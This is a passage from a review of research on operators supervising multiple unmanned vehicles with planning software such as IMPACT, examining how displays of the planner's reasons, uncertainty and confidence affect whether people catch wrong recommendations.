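The researchers did not make any play fail, and each play matched a task that participants had to do. Fern and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to this match and warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit missions in which the tasks change often. An operator who has only a few plays may call the nearest one, and the software may carry it out perfectly when the situation needed something else. The operator shares responsibility for this form of brittleness, and a display of the software's reasons would not necessarily reveal it.

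### One play from call to execution

Suppose smoke is drifting across the base and the commander asks by chat for a view of the flight line, where aircraft are parked. The operator can call the air surveillance play for that location in several ways. With a mouse or a finger, the operator selects the play's icon and then picks the location from a list or on the map. In the later version, selecting a place on the map opens a circular menu of the plays possible there, and selecting a vehicle opens a menu of the plays it can perform. To call the play by voice, the operator presses a foot pedal and says "air surveillance at the flight line".

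An agent then compares the available vehicles on estimated travel time, fuel use, environmental conditions and other factors, and recommends one. A separate algorithm computes the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones. The map shows plans in preparation with dashed lines and running plans with solid lines.

The recommendation depends on the information the software has. For example, one drone might be able to reach the flight line in two minutes with an ordinary camera, and another in five minutes with an infrared camera that can see through smoke. If the software has no information about the smoke, it may recommend the faster drone, which would arrive on time by a safe route but be unable to see through the smoke. The operator can correct this by setting the visibility or the type of sensor, after which the software compares the vehicles again. Operators can also choose what the plan should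 optimise, such as low impact, pick the vehicle themselves or change how it circles the target. The laboratory's designers worked on displays that set candidate plans side by side, so that operators could see the trade-offs between them.

In the later version, operators could also ask the software questions by voice, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest. The answers help operators understand a recommendation but are a weak check on it, because they come from the same system. If the software lacks a fact, both the answer and the plan will probably omit it.

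The plan starts only when the operator clicks a check mark or says "confirm". IMPACT therefore uses management by consent for plays. Unlike in OPS-USERS, the operator approves the choice of vehicle as well as the task. Once confirmed, the play appears in a list of active plays that shows its progress.

A spoken call can go wrong before planning begins. In tests, the speech recogniser got about 22% of words wrong, even in phrases it was supposed to understand. If mistakes were independent from word to word, a six-word command would have had about a 77% chance of containing at least one. In practice, many mistakes would produce no valid command, and others would not change the meaning. But if the recogniser mistook one gate for another, the planner would produce a good plan for the wrong gate. The operator could notice the mistake from the recognised text, which appeared on a bar for two seconds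 and remained in a chat window, or from the location on the map.

### Other software that checks the plan

Once a play is running, a separate part of IMPACT monitors it and alerts the operator if, for example, a vehicle will not arrive in time. The operator therefore does not have to watch a dozen arrival times. People do this badly, as MIT's MAUVE experiments showed when overlooked aircraft waited a long time. The alerts cover only whether the plan is going as intended. In the smoke example, the drone with the ordinary camera would arrive on schedule, so an arrival-time monitor would not alert the operator.

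Software can also check a plan before it starts. Hughes and colleagues describe an earlier project at the laboratory that used model checking, a method for verifying that a system obeys stated rules. A program builds a simplified model of the mission with a finite number of states, such as "drone at bridge" or "convoy in tunnel". It then searches the possible sequences of states for any that break a rule.

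The rules are formulas in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always" and "until". For a drone escorting a convoy, an operator might require that the convoy stay out of a tunnel until a drone has scouted it:

¬*enter* U *scouted*

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Suppose the planner sends the only available drone to a bridge first and the tunnel second. If the convoy could reach the tunnel before the drone does, the model contains a sequence that breaks the rule, and the checker can show that sequence to the operator. A person looking at the two routes on a map might miss the problem, because each route is sensible by itself and only the timing is wrong.

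Few drone operators can write such formulas, so the laboratory built an editor in which the operator composes rules in English and the software translates them into formulas. To find out what rules operators would need, the researchers asked experienced in-house staff to think aloud while working through a convoy mission in which the convoy changed route and the drones could not meet every demand.

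This approach moves part of the operator's work from inspecting plans to stating what a good plan must do. It should help with rules known in advance, such as no-fly zones and rules of engagement, but it does not help when nobody thought to write the relevant rule, which is when planners tend to be brittle. Operators may also come to take the lack of an alert as approval, much as ALOA participants missed a router error after a run of reliable trials. The IMPACT evaluations did not test how operators behave when both the planner and its monitor miss a problem.

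### Evaluations with six and twelve vehicles

The laboratory's early evaluation of IMPACT used six simulated vehicles: three aircraft, two ground vehicles and a boat. Seven men took part, three with experience of flying drones and four from the Air Force's security forces, who had defended bases in countries such as Afghanistan and Iraq. One ran out of time, so the results cover the other six. After about an hour of training, each had a 20-minute mission in which he called about five of the 13 available plays. The evaluation was meant to find problems in the design and did not compare IMPACT with another system.

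Most of the problems concerned the input methods. Operators strongly preferred the mouse. Only two used speech and only one used touch, and he never completed a play by touch. The play icons on the touchscreen were about 6 mm across, while the US military's design standard recommends 15 mm. When operators completed a play correctly, speech took on average only 2.5 seconds longer than the mouse, but they sometimes had to repeat a spoken command several times.

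A larger evaluation compared IMPACT with a baseline system that represented the state of the art but lacked plays and speech control. Eight operators each now had 12 vehicles, four of each kind, some of them armed. The operators were seven men and one woman, with an average age of about 44. Six had flown drones such as the Predator or the Global Hawk, one had been a drone sensor operator, and one was an expert in base defence. They trained for a full day and completed four one-hour missions the next day, two with each system. The missions differed in the number and spacing of tasks.

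Operators performed better with IMPACT than with the baseline on several mission measures, needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out plays, and rated it as more usable. Because everyone used both systems, in counterbalanced order, differences in individual skill cannot explain the result. However, IMPACT differed from the baseline in many ways at once. It offered 25 plays, spoken questions, a task manager, displays of the planner's reasons and monitoring of running plays. The comparison therefore supports the package as a whole but does not show which part helped or whether operators examined the plans they approved.

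With IMPACT, the eight operators called 388 plays in 16 hours of missions, or one every two and a half minutes. They called only three by speech and none by touch. The three spoken plays show how management by consent can delay action. Operators left the plans on the screen, ready but unconfirmed, while they called other plays, and took an average of 14 minutes to deal with them. With so few cases, the delay may reflect unfamiliarity with speech. Speech was more useful for getting information. Despite the recogniser's mistakes, operators chose it for most of the questions they had to ask the software in order to answer the commander.

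In the published design of these evaluations, the experimenters planted no planner errors. Operators had to respond to threats to the base and requests from the commander. The results therefore include no rates of misuse, disuse or correct rejection, and operators who approved every plan unread might have scored as well as careful ones if the plans were good.

The larger evaluation had enough plans to study this. If one plan in five had been wrong, as in the ALOA trials, operators would have seen about 78 wrong plans in total, or roughly ten each. That would have allowed a useful estimate for the group, but only a rough one for any individual. Researchers later ran separate experiments with simplified versions of the base-defence task, in which some recommendations were deliberately wrong.

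### Autonomous Warrior 2018

Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States developed a version called Allied IMPACT through their defence research partnership, the Technical Cooperation Program. In November 2018, more than 100 scientists brought it to Autonomous Warrior, a trial of unmanned systems at the naval base HMAS Creswell in Jervis Bay, Australia. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) describes the event. The system combined 22 components from 14 organisations, and one operator managed 17 vehicles, six real and 11 simulated.

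Two of the new components affect whether an operator can catch a bad plan. The first recommended areas to search, using intelligence reports and its own simulations of how a threat might behave. Its advice is therefore likely to be poor when an intruder behaves in a way the simulations did not include. The second, called Narrative, briefed operators using a virtual human figure and a map. On request, it could explain a recommendation and show where the information came from, so an operator with time to ask could notice that a plan relied on an old or doubtful report.

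In six live trials, which covered smuggling, protection of a military unit and an attack on a base, an experienced operator ran the system. Seven military experts from four of the countries watched and rated it. In seven one-hour simulated trials, the experts ran the system themselves and dealt with four types of event and 35 tasks.

Mission completeness averaged above 92%, which means fewer than three of the 35 tasks were left undone if all count equally. The experts took an average of about 100 seconds to respond to intruders and about 69 seconds to answer the commander's questions, and more than 95% of their answers were correct. Workload was acceptable, although they dropped some less valuable tasks to keep up. They generally rated their situation awareness as high. Six of the seven saw great value in the concept for future operations, six thought it could reduce the number of people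 needed, and all seven thought it could shorten responses to new events.

These results are encouraging for a system assembled from so many parts, but the trials had no comparison system, so the faster responses and smaller crews are the experts' predictions. High self-rated awareness is also weak evidence of actual awareness. The figure of 17 vehicles comes from one demonstration in which fewer than half the vehicles were real, and it does not establish how many vehicles an operator can supervise before performance declines.

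Trust varied between the experts. Pongracic and colleagues think this was probably because the system was immature and some experts understood it better than others. One expert said that operators needed to use it more to build trust and "learn the nuances of the system". It is impossible to tell whose trust was appropriate, because the trials, as described, included no planted planner errors. The researchers listed violations flagged by the plan monitor and the accuracy of weapon use among their measures, but published results for neither. Even a count of violations would show only how often the software found a fault, not whether the operator would have found it alone.

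### Teammates and the redesigned task manager

An operator who calls a play every few minutes has difficulty remembering which tasks still need one, so IMPACT's task manager lists them. In the 12-vehicle evaluation, it turned incoming chat messages into checklists of standard steps, and the operator could start the appropriate play from the list. Two of the eight operators called most of their plays this way. The checklists give the operator another recommendation to follow, about which play to call, so a mistake in one could lead to a well-planned but unnecessary manoeuvre.

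The laboratory then adapted the task manager for teams in which several operators, some of them software, each have their own vehicles. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) reports how 24 people responded to it, half of whom had worked with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. This version showed each task as an icon, in rows arranged by priority. The line around the icon was solid for the operator's own tasks, dotted for a teammate's and a mixture of dots and dashes for shared ones. The operator had to open a separate window to see the steps within a task or whether anyone had completed them.

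Participants rated the design favourably, with averages between 4.0 and 4.5 on a five-point scale for its appearance, icons, priorities and the clarity of the next steps. But they commented that they had to open a window to learn a task's status, could not easily tell which play belonged to which task, and wanted to see at a glance how the work was divided.

Frost and colleagues redesigned the display without removing any functions. A bar under each icon now has one section per step, which fills when the step is complete. Each task has its own colour, which its plays share on the map and the other displays. Columns have replaced the outlines, with one for the operator's own tasks, one for shared tasks and others for each teammate. They expected operators to be more effective with the new version and to prefer it, but had not yet compared it with the old one. They also planned to vary the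 number of teammates and the complexity of the mission, and to explore letting one operator borrow another's vehicle.

The changes should help operators notice unfinished work, which is a weakness of supervision with many vehicles. They help less with noticing bad work, because a filled section shows that someone has completed a step but not whether the right vehicle went. The new display also hides teammates' tasks until the operator asks for them. This reduces clutter, though participants disagreed about whether those tasks should be visible. An operator who seldom opens the extra columns will have little chance to question an autonomous teammate's decisions. Frost and colleagues do not report planting any errors by the autonomous teammate, so how often people would catch one remains unmeasured.

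## Experiments on explaining IMPACT's recommended plans

The US Army Research Laboratory tested how often IMPACT's operators would approve a bad plan, which the Air Force's evaluations had not measured. It reduced the base-defence job to a series of choices between two plans and made some of the recommendations wrong. It also varied how much the screen showed about the planner's reasons, predictions and uncertainty, using the SAT model to decide what to include in each version.

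An early summary of the work, *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), reports that people and software performed better together as transparency increased, and that participants calibrated their trust more appropriately. The experiments support the performance claim much better than the trust claim.

### Plan A or plan B

Each participant supervised two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. Before each mission, the participant received four messages containing patrol reports, updates on the vehicles' condition or information from the commander. Two of the four were relevant to the mission. The planner, which these studies call an intelligent agent, then offered a recommended plan (plan A) and a backup (plan B), and the participant chose one.

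In three of every eight missions, plan B was the better choice because the planner lacked fresh intelligence or an update to the commander's instructions. The participant had that information in messages, which could reveal the planner's error.

Suppose the mission is to search a stretch of water for a suspicious boat. Plan A sends the fastest vessel, and plan B sends a slower one whose sensors cover more water. The commander has sent a message preferring a thorough search to a quick one, but the planner still ranks plan A first. A participant who sees only the name of plan A has to remember the message and work out that A is the quick plan. If the screen shows that plan A ranked first because of its speed, the participant only has to notice that speed is no longer the commander's priority.

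Someone who accepted plan A every time, without reading anything, would be right in five of the eight missions, or 62.5%. Choosing at random would average 50%. A display has to raise accuracy well above 62.5% before people's checking adds much.

The two-plan format also made it easier to reject the recommended plan than it would be in real operations. Rejecting plan A meant choosing plan B, which was correct whenever A was wrong. Participants therefore never had to devise their own plan and could not replace one wrong plan with another.

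### Adding reasons, then uncertainty

In the first experiment, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), every participant used three displays. The basic one gave only a description of the plan, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". Another added the reasons for the plan, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. The fullest display also marked uncertainty in the planner's reasoning by making the relevant wedge or vehicle icon see-through and adding a line of text, for example that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

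Bhaskara's (2017) review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives the rates for the two fuller displays and how much the reasons raised each rate above that of the basic display. The basic display's rates in the table come from subtracting those gains, and the overall accuracy and d′ figures are calculated from the rates.

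| Display or strategy | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Overall accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every plan A | 100% | 0% | 62.5% | 0 |
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.8 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.1 |

With the basic display, participants did less than six points better than someone who accepted every plan. They rejected just over half of the wrong plans, but also about a quarter of the right ones. Showing the reasons for a plan improved both rates. Adding uncertainty information raised the correct rejection rate by another 14 points, a significant gain, but barely changed the correct acceptance rate.

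The uncertainty display seems to have made participants better at telling good plans from bad ones, not just more reluctant to accept plans. Correct rejection rose from 67% to 81%, while correct acceptance went from 87% to 89%. If participants had only become more reluctant, correct acceptance would have fallen to about 75%. The d′ values behind this comparison come from group averages and are only approximate.

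The rates are less precise for any one person. If each display had a single set of eight missions, a participant saw only three wrong plans with it, so catching one more or one fewer changed that person's detection rate by a third. Even with the fullest display, participants missed about one in five wrong plans.

Mercado and colleagues found no difference between the displays in decision time or NASA-TLX workload ratings. Participants rated the two fuller displays as more usable than the basic one. They rated their trust in the planner's analysis of information separately from their trust in its recommendations. Trust in the analysis did not differ between displays. Trust in the recommendations was higher with the fullest display than with the basic one, and the display with reasons did not differ significantly from either. Participants gave these ratings at the end of the first set of missions,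 so they reflect early impressions.

### Separating predictions from uncertainty

Because that experiment had combined uncertainty with predictions in a single top level, the laboratory ran a follow-up with 53 students that separated the two. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) is the journal account of the follow-up. Every display now included the planner's reasons, so the follow-up shows the effect of adding information to those reasons but can't show whether giving reasons is better than giving a recommendation alone.

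The display with reasons showed how heavily the planner weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and described the main strengths of each plan. The next display added each plan's predicted performance on those four factors and a sentence about the expected result, such as which drone would arrive first. The most detailed display also listed the information the planner lacked and the assumptions it used instead. In one case, the time needed to find a man was uncertain, and the planner assumed a quick search.

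Stating the assumption behind a plan probably makes a bad plan easier to catch. An operator who has just read that the man is hiding in a crowded area will see what is wrong with the plan if told that it depends on finding him quickly. Being told only that the length of the search is uncertain gives the operator little to act on.

Participants correctly accepted and correctly rejected plans more often with the fullest display than with reasons alone, and their rated workload did not change. Unlike in the first experiment, decisions took longer, by a few seconds. Bhaskara worked from an earlier conference paper on the experiment and found that it ranked the displays by correct acceptance without giving the statistics behind the ranking. The ranking does not show how far above 62.5% each group was, so it is a weaker result than the first experiment's percentages.

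Participants rated the fullest display the least usable of the three, even though they made their best decisions with it. They trusted the planner's recommendations most when the display showed predictions but not their uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which summarises two of the Army's studies, likewise reports that trust rose with transparency "only to a degree" and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further. A design team that chose the display users liked best would have left out the information that helped them most.

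### The manner of the explanation

Another experiment varied how much the agent explained and whether it was critical or complimentary. The 26 participants whose data the researchers analysed agreed with the critical agent more when it explained less.

This result doesn't necessarily count against explanation. People were right to agree less often if the longer explanations exposed weak advice, but the lower agreement was disuse if the explanations merely gave irritated participants something to argue with. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these cases. At the error rate of the two earlier experiments, someone who always agreed would make the correct decision 62.5% of the time. The finding does suggest that an explanation's effect depends on who seems to be giving it, though this is tentative with 26 participants.

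Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2023) took up this question in a journal paper, *Agent transparency in mixed-initiative multi-UxV control*, on how software collaborators should "speak their minds". It considers how an agent should express itself as well as how much it should disclose. How an agent expresses itself is a practical choice for Allied IMPACT, which has a virtual human briefer.

### Does transparency calibrate trust?

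Bhaskara uses "calibrated trust" to mean relying on a planner when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. By that definition, the first experiment did improve calibration, but the claim about trust is then only another way of reporting the acceptance and rejection rates.

A stricter definition of calibration requires people's trust to match the planner's reliability. Neither experiment could test this, because the planner was wrong in three of eight missions with every display. In the first experiment, people trusted the recommendations more with the fullest display than with the basic one, although the planner was no more reliable. To show calibration, the researchers would have had to vary the planner's reliability and find that people trusted a more reliable planner more and checked it less.

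The Army team's *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) argues that a planner that reveals its uncertainty can earn more trust even when it is less reliable, because people come to trust its ability to identify its own limits. That trust would be sensible, but the ratings that rose in the first experiment concerned the planner's suggestions and decisions in general, and in the follow-up those ratings were highest when the screen left out uncertainty.

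A related set of Army experiments also shows that trust and good judgement can diverge. Participants guided a convoy of crewed and uncrewed vehicles through a city while a software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. They also had to watch for threats and answer messages from their commanders. Wright and colleagues, whose results Bhaskara reviews, compared recommendations given with no reason, with a reason such as dense fog in the area, and with both the reason and the age of the report behind it.

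Participants wrongly accepted RoboLeader's advice least often when it came with a reason alone. When the age of the report was added, wrong acceptances rose to a level not significantly different from that with no explanation. According to Bhaskara, the researchers thought the extra detail created ambiguity. Rated trust was also lowest with the reason alone, and it was highest when the age of the report was included. The trust pattern was slight, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more information brings trust into line with reliability.

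The two IMPACT experiments did not show that participants understood the situation better. Bhaskara found that only one of the five transparency studies published by 2017 had measured situation awareness, and that study involved a single robot carrying supplies for a squad of soldiers. Showing predictions helped people understand the robot's reasons and anticipate its actions, but adding information about uncertainty did not help further. Bhaskara therefore asks for direct measures of operators' awareness and of their mental models of the planner. Without these measures, researchers cannot tell whether better decisions come from a general understanding of how the planner works or simply from seeing the relevant factor on the screen at the right moment.

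### How far the results extend

The planner was wrong 37.5% of the time, nearly twice as often as ALOA's software, which gave people a constant reason to check it. Within a set of eight missions, at most five correct recommendations could come in a row, so people had little chance to become complacent. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether explanations would help someone who sees a bad plan after 50 good ones.

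Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the planner's error rate. Suppose the planner were wrong only 5% of the time and participants judged plans as well as they did with the fullest display. In 100 plans, they would stop about four of the five bad ones and reject about ten of the 95 good ones. Their accuracy would be roughly 89%, against 95% for accepting everything. If all mistakes count equally, checking at those rates beats accepting everything only when the planner is wrong more than about 12% of the time. Rejecting ten good plans to stop four bad ones may still be worthwhile if a bad plan sends an armed drone to the wrong place. In practice, people would probably also accept plans more readily as errors became rarer, and might then miss a larger share of them.

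The experimenters also gave participants the decisive information. Two of the four messages were relevant, and they arrived just before the decision. Participants had to connect a message with a plan, which is a real part of a supervisor's job, but they did not have to find the message among dozens, remember it for half an hour or suspect that something was missing. The Army team can fairly reply that this arrangement reflects the operator's role. Their 2018 paper describes an operator who learns from the planner's explanation that it used three constraints, knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters, and tells it to plan again without that constraint. Without the explanation, the operator might never realise that the plan was poor. That is a good argument for showing reasons, but it depends on the operator already knowing about the report.

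Even when the recommendation was wrong, the information that explained it was always accurate. Real planners can fail in ways that make the explanation wrong too. If a faulty sensor reports clear air over a foggy harbour, the display will show good visibility as a reason for the plan, and a careful operator who reads it may trust the wrong plan more. The experiments tested one kind of brittleness, in which the planner calculates correctly from incomplete information. They did not test incorrect data, calculation errors or a scoring formula with the wrong weights.

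Finally, participants made one decision at a time. In the 12-vehicle evaluation, operators called a play about every two and a half minutes, so an extra five seconds per plan would take up only about 3% of the average interval. But the delay could matter a good deal when three plans are waiting and a fourth vehicle needs attention, which is also when operators are most likely to skip the explanation and read only the recommendation. The researchers accept that the added time could be harmful in urgent tasks and that their results may not carry over to other settings. A study by Helldin and colleagues, cited in the Army team's 2018 paper, gives some support for the concern about time. In that study, information about uncertainty improved people's use of a target classifier but slowed their decisions and raised their workload. According to Bhaskara, as of 2017 nobody had tested whether time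 pressure or a heavier workload would cancel the benefit of transparency.

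## Australian experiments on accepting or rejecting vehicle recommendations

The Army's experiments with IMPACT did not establish whether people would still catch a planner's errors if the errors were rarer or people had less time to decide. Shayne Loft and other psychologists at the University of Western Australia have since varied both error frequency and decision time. They designed their displays in consultation with the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian agency for which Bhaskara reviewed the transparency research.

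In these experiments, a participant chooses between two vehicles for a mission, and a decision aid recommends one of them. Each choice takes 10 to 20 seconds, so one person can make 100 or more in a session and typically sees 10 to 50 wrong recommendations. The drawback is limited realism, since the vehicles need no attention after the choice and nearly all the participants were students with at most about an hour of training.

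### One mission from start to finish

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) describe the task in most detail in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. A map shows an area to search and two vehicles, which can be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats. Three numbers beside each vehicle show how long it would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Lower is better for all three. Another window gives the weight of each number in that mission as a percentage, and the right vehicle is the one that does better on the numbers carrying most of the weight.

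Four environmental conditions, such as thunderstorms, also appear on the map. A label beside each shows which number it changes and by how much, but a condition counts only if it lies on a vehicle's route. The decision aid, called the Recommender, adjusts the numbers for these conditions, compares the vehicles, and lists the one it recommends as plan A and the other as plan B. The participant has 60 seconds to pick one.

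In one published example, the choice is between a ground vehicle and a drone. Arrival time is weighted at 20%, discoverability at 40% and fuel at 40%. The ground vehicle is better on time and fuel, which together make up 60% of the weight, so it is the right choice. One condition on the drone's route adds 14 minutes to its journey.

Suppose the map gives 30 minutes for the drone and 41 for the ground vehicle (both figures are invented). With the delay, the drone needs 44 minutes, so the ground vehicle is quicker. If the Recommender adds only ten minutes, it calculates 40 for the drone and ranks it first on time. The drone is also better on discoverability, so it now leads on criteria carrying 60% of the weight, and the Recommender wrongly proposes it. If discoverability had carried 80% of the weight, the drone would have been the right choice despite the error. The experimenters included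 harmless errors like this so that participants could not simply reject plan A whenever they saw a mistake.

When the Recommender made an error, it had either left out a relevant condition or got its effect wrong. The map and the messages listing the conditions were always correct, so the screen showed everything needed to catch an error.

The work needed to catch a mistake by the Recommender depended on the display. The plainer of the two displays in this experiment had bars for each vehicle's final scores. To catch the mistake in the example, a participant had to add 30 and 14 from the map and notice that the bar showed 40. The fuller display also showed the original score, the amount the Recommender had added and a symbol for the condition it had considered. With it, a participant could catch a mistake without adding, by noticing that the bar showed 10 where the map showed 14 or, if the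 Recommender had overlooked the condition, that the symbol was missing.

After each mission, participants learned whether the Recommender's advice and their own decision had been correct. Operators in the field rarely find this out immediately. The feedback probably helped participants learn how often to expect errors, and it may have kept them checking when they would otherwise have stopped.

### When the aid's reliability changes

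Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people 120 missions each. Each person used one of the two displays and a Recommender that was 65% or 90% reliable. The researchers told participants only that the aid was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable, without giving the percentages. A mission counted as reliable only if both the plan and the information behind it were correct, so the share of wrong plans was somewhat lower than 35% and 10%. At the higher reliability, each person saw at most 12 wrong plans.

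Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the information was accurate. When the plan was right, they succeeded only if they accepted it and judged the information correctly. By this measure, the fuller display raised success from 88% to 94%. With the plainer display, people who had the less reliable aid did about one standard deviation worse than those who had the more reliable one, but with the fuller display the gap was not significant.

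The researchers conclude that transparency removed the disuse that an unreliable aid causes. They found the same pattern in the 90 missions that were identical in both conditions, so a different mix of missions does not explain it. But their measure doesn't quite support the conclusion, because it counts people as failing both when they reject a right plan and when they accept it but wrongly say that its information is faulty. People who expect errors may well suspect the information more often while still choosing the recommended vehicle, so the score doesn't measure how many right plans people rejected.

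Participants with the fuller display rejected 76% of wrong plans when the aid was less reliable but only 65% when it was more reliable. With the more reliable aid, participants with the plainer display rejected 67%, so the fuller display's additional explanation did not help people reject wrong plans. The drop from 76% to 65% is uncertain, because the published p-value of 0.02 corresponds to a one-sided test (it would be about 0.04 in a two-sided test) and the interaction between reliability and display was not significant.

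Fewer bad plans can get through even when the detection rate is lower. If every unreliable mission had contained a wrong plan, people with the fuller display would have accepted about four of 12 wrong plans from the better aid and about ten of 42 from the worse one. Making the aid less reliable to keep operators alert would therefore let more wrong plans through, even though operators would catch a larger share of them.

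Correct decisions were also faster with the fuller display, averaging 13.5 seconds against 18.0 with the plainer one, and workload was lower, at 53 against 58 on the NASA-TLX scale. Higher reliability also made correct decisions faster (14.3 seconds against 17.2) but did not significantly change workload.

Trust followed the aid's reliability, at 3.1 out of 5 for the more reliable aid and 2.3 for the less reliable one, and did not depend on the display. The IMPACT experiments could not test this kind of calibration. Calibrated trust did not make people good at spotting rare errors. Gegoff and colleagues think participants with the more reliable aid examined the explanation less closely. They acknowledge that these participants may instead have looked at it without understanding it, and suggest using eye tracking to find out.

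### Better judgement or readier acceptance

The next experiment makes it easier to separate these effects. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested 131 undergraduates on 200 missions each, 100 with each of two displays. Participants had 25 seconds per mission, and the Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions. The simpler display showed less than its counterpart in the previous experiment, giving only how heavily the Recommender weighted each capability. The more detailed display again showed the Recommender's calculations.

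About half the participants also saw a message that the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They had learned in training that these meant 60% and 90%, and the figures were accurate. In the table below, the first two columns cover all 131 people, and the last two cover the 67 who saw the messages. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 10 after each mission.

| | Plainer display | Fuller display | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
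|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted | 86% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong plans rejected | 72% | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

With the fuller display, people accepted more of the right plans (91%, up from 86%) and rejected about the same share of the wrong ones (73%, compared with 72%). If they had only become more willing to accept plans, the same rise in correct acceptances would have lowered correct rejections to about 63%, so the fuller display did help people tell right plans from wrong ones.

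The improvement was almost entirely in accepting good advice, because participants also became more inclined to accept recommendations. If that inclination had stayed as it was with the plainer display, the same improvement in judgement would have led them to accept about 89% of correct plans and reject about 77% of wrong ones. These estimates use the group's average rates, which give slightly lower d′ values than the published ones, because the researchers calculated d′ for each person and then averaged.

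Participants were still slightly more sceptical than was best for accuracy. With three in four plans correct and a d′ of 2.15, accuracy is highest at a response criterion (c) of about −0.5, and theirs was −0.39.

In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, which was better than the Recommender's own 75%. With its advice, their overall accuracy was about 83% on the plainer display and about 87% on the fuller one. Advice on the plainer display mostly made people faster, at about 12 seconds per correct decision instead of 14. The comparison with practice is rough because practice came first and was short.

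### What a confidence message changes

The confidence messages made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, although people clearly used them. When the message was "highly confident", people decided faster, accepted more right plans and rejected fewer wrong ones. In the last two columns of the table, d′ is almost the same but c is very different, which is consistent with people becoming more willing to accept plans without becoming better at judging them.

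d′ is hard to estimate precisely here because each person saw only five wrong plans marked "highly confident" with each display. To avoid an infinite d′, the researchers scored anyone who rejected all five as having wrongly accepted half a plan, or 10%. This correction lowers the d′ of the best performers and may be why both values are lower than those for the same people's overall results.

For a participant with a d′ of about 2, the best possible use of the two message labels would have raised accuracy by only about one and a half percentage points. It would have meant rejecting fewer than half of the wrong plans marked "highly confident", since nine in ten plans with that label were right. Participants did not accept those plans that readily. They were right on about 88% of "highly confident" missions, slightly less than if they had accepted every plan, and on about 82% of "somewhat confident"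 missions, where accepting every plan would have scored 60%.

McGuirl and Sarter's earlier experiment on in-flight icing had more favourable results. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that the aid in that study was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low. The pilots could therefore gain by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some did, even when the advice was correct. The Australian students could not gain in this way, because advice labelled "somewhat confident" was right 60% of the time.

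The researchers had also hoped that a low-confidence message would prompt people to study the explanation more closely, making the two aids together better than either alone, but they found no sign of this. They warn that a confidence message may do harm when software lacks important information, because it can then report high confidence in a wrong plan. In this experiment, participants accepted such plans 36% of the time, compared with 26% for wrong plans with the less confident message.

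### The same display without a recommendation

The flight-planning studies suggested that an early recommendation influences how people assess a situation. If so, designers might do better to show the analysis without a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. One group saw only the map and the weights, another also saw bars with final scores, and a third saw the full calculations. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without.

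The recommended vehicle was wrong on 17.5% of missions, and about as many other missions contained a calculation error that didn't affect the choice. Missions without a recommendation had the same kinds of errors in their displays, so participants could be misled by faulty information there too.

Participants chose correctly 89% of the time with the recommendation and 85% without it. They were also slightly faster with it, taking 16.1 seconds per correct decision instead of 17.4, and their workload did not change. With a recommendation, those who saw the additional information were right 91% of the time. The averages imply that those who did not see it were right about 85% of the time, barely better than the 82.5% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

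Without a recommendation, the additional information raised accuracy from about 83% to 86%, which was not a significant increase. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information helped only when a recommendation came with it, but the data do not establish this. The effect was significant with a recommendation, but it did not differ significantly from the effect without one (p = 0.28). A safer conclusion is that removing the recommendation did not make the information more useful.

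Some evidence suggests that people examined the display more closely when they had to choose alone. They correctly judged whether its information was accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. The similar accuracy suggests that these participants were not ignoring the explanation when they had advice, though they knew they would be asked about the explanation's accuracy on every mission.

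That question also complicates the comparison between displays. Only the groups with additional information had to answer it, which gave them an extra reason to inspect the screen. This may account for some of their extra accuracy and for their slower decisions, which averaged 17.8 seconds, compared with 14.2 for the group without the information.

The full calculations were again easier to use than the bars showing only final scores. Correct decisions took 15.7 seconds with the calculations and 19.9 with the bars, and workload ratings were 53 and 59. The group with no additional information rated its workload at 51, so workload was highest with the partial explanation, perhaps because people tried to check the totals without seeing the calculations behind them.

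Gegoff and colleagues report that the additional information raised sensitivity, with d′ between 1.97 and 2.53 across the groups, and made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender. They give the separate rates for right and wrong recommendations in a supplement.

### Letting people choose the explanation

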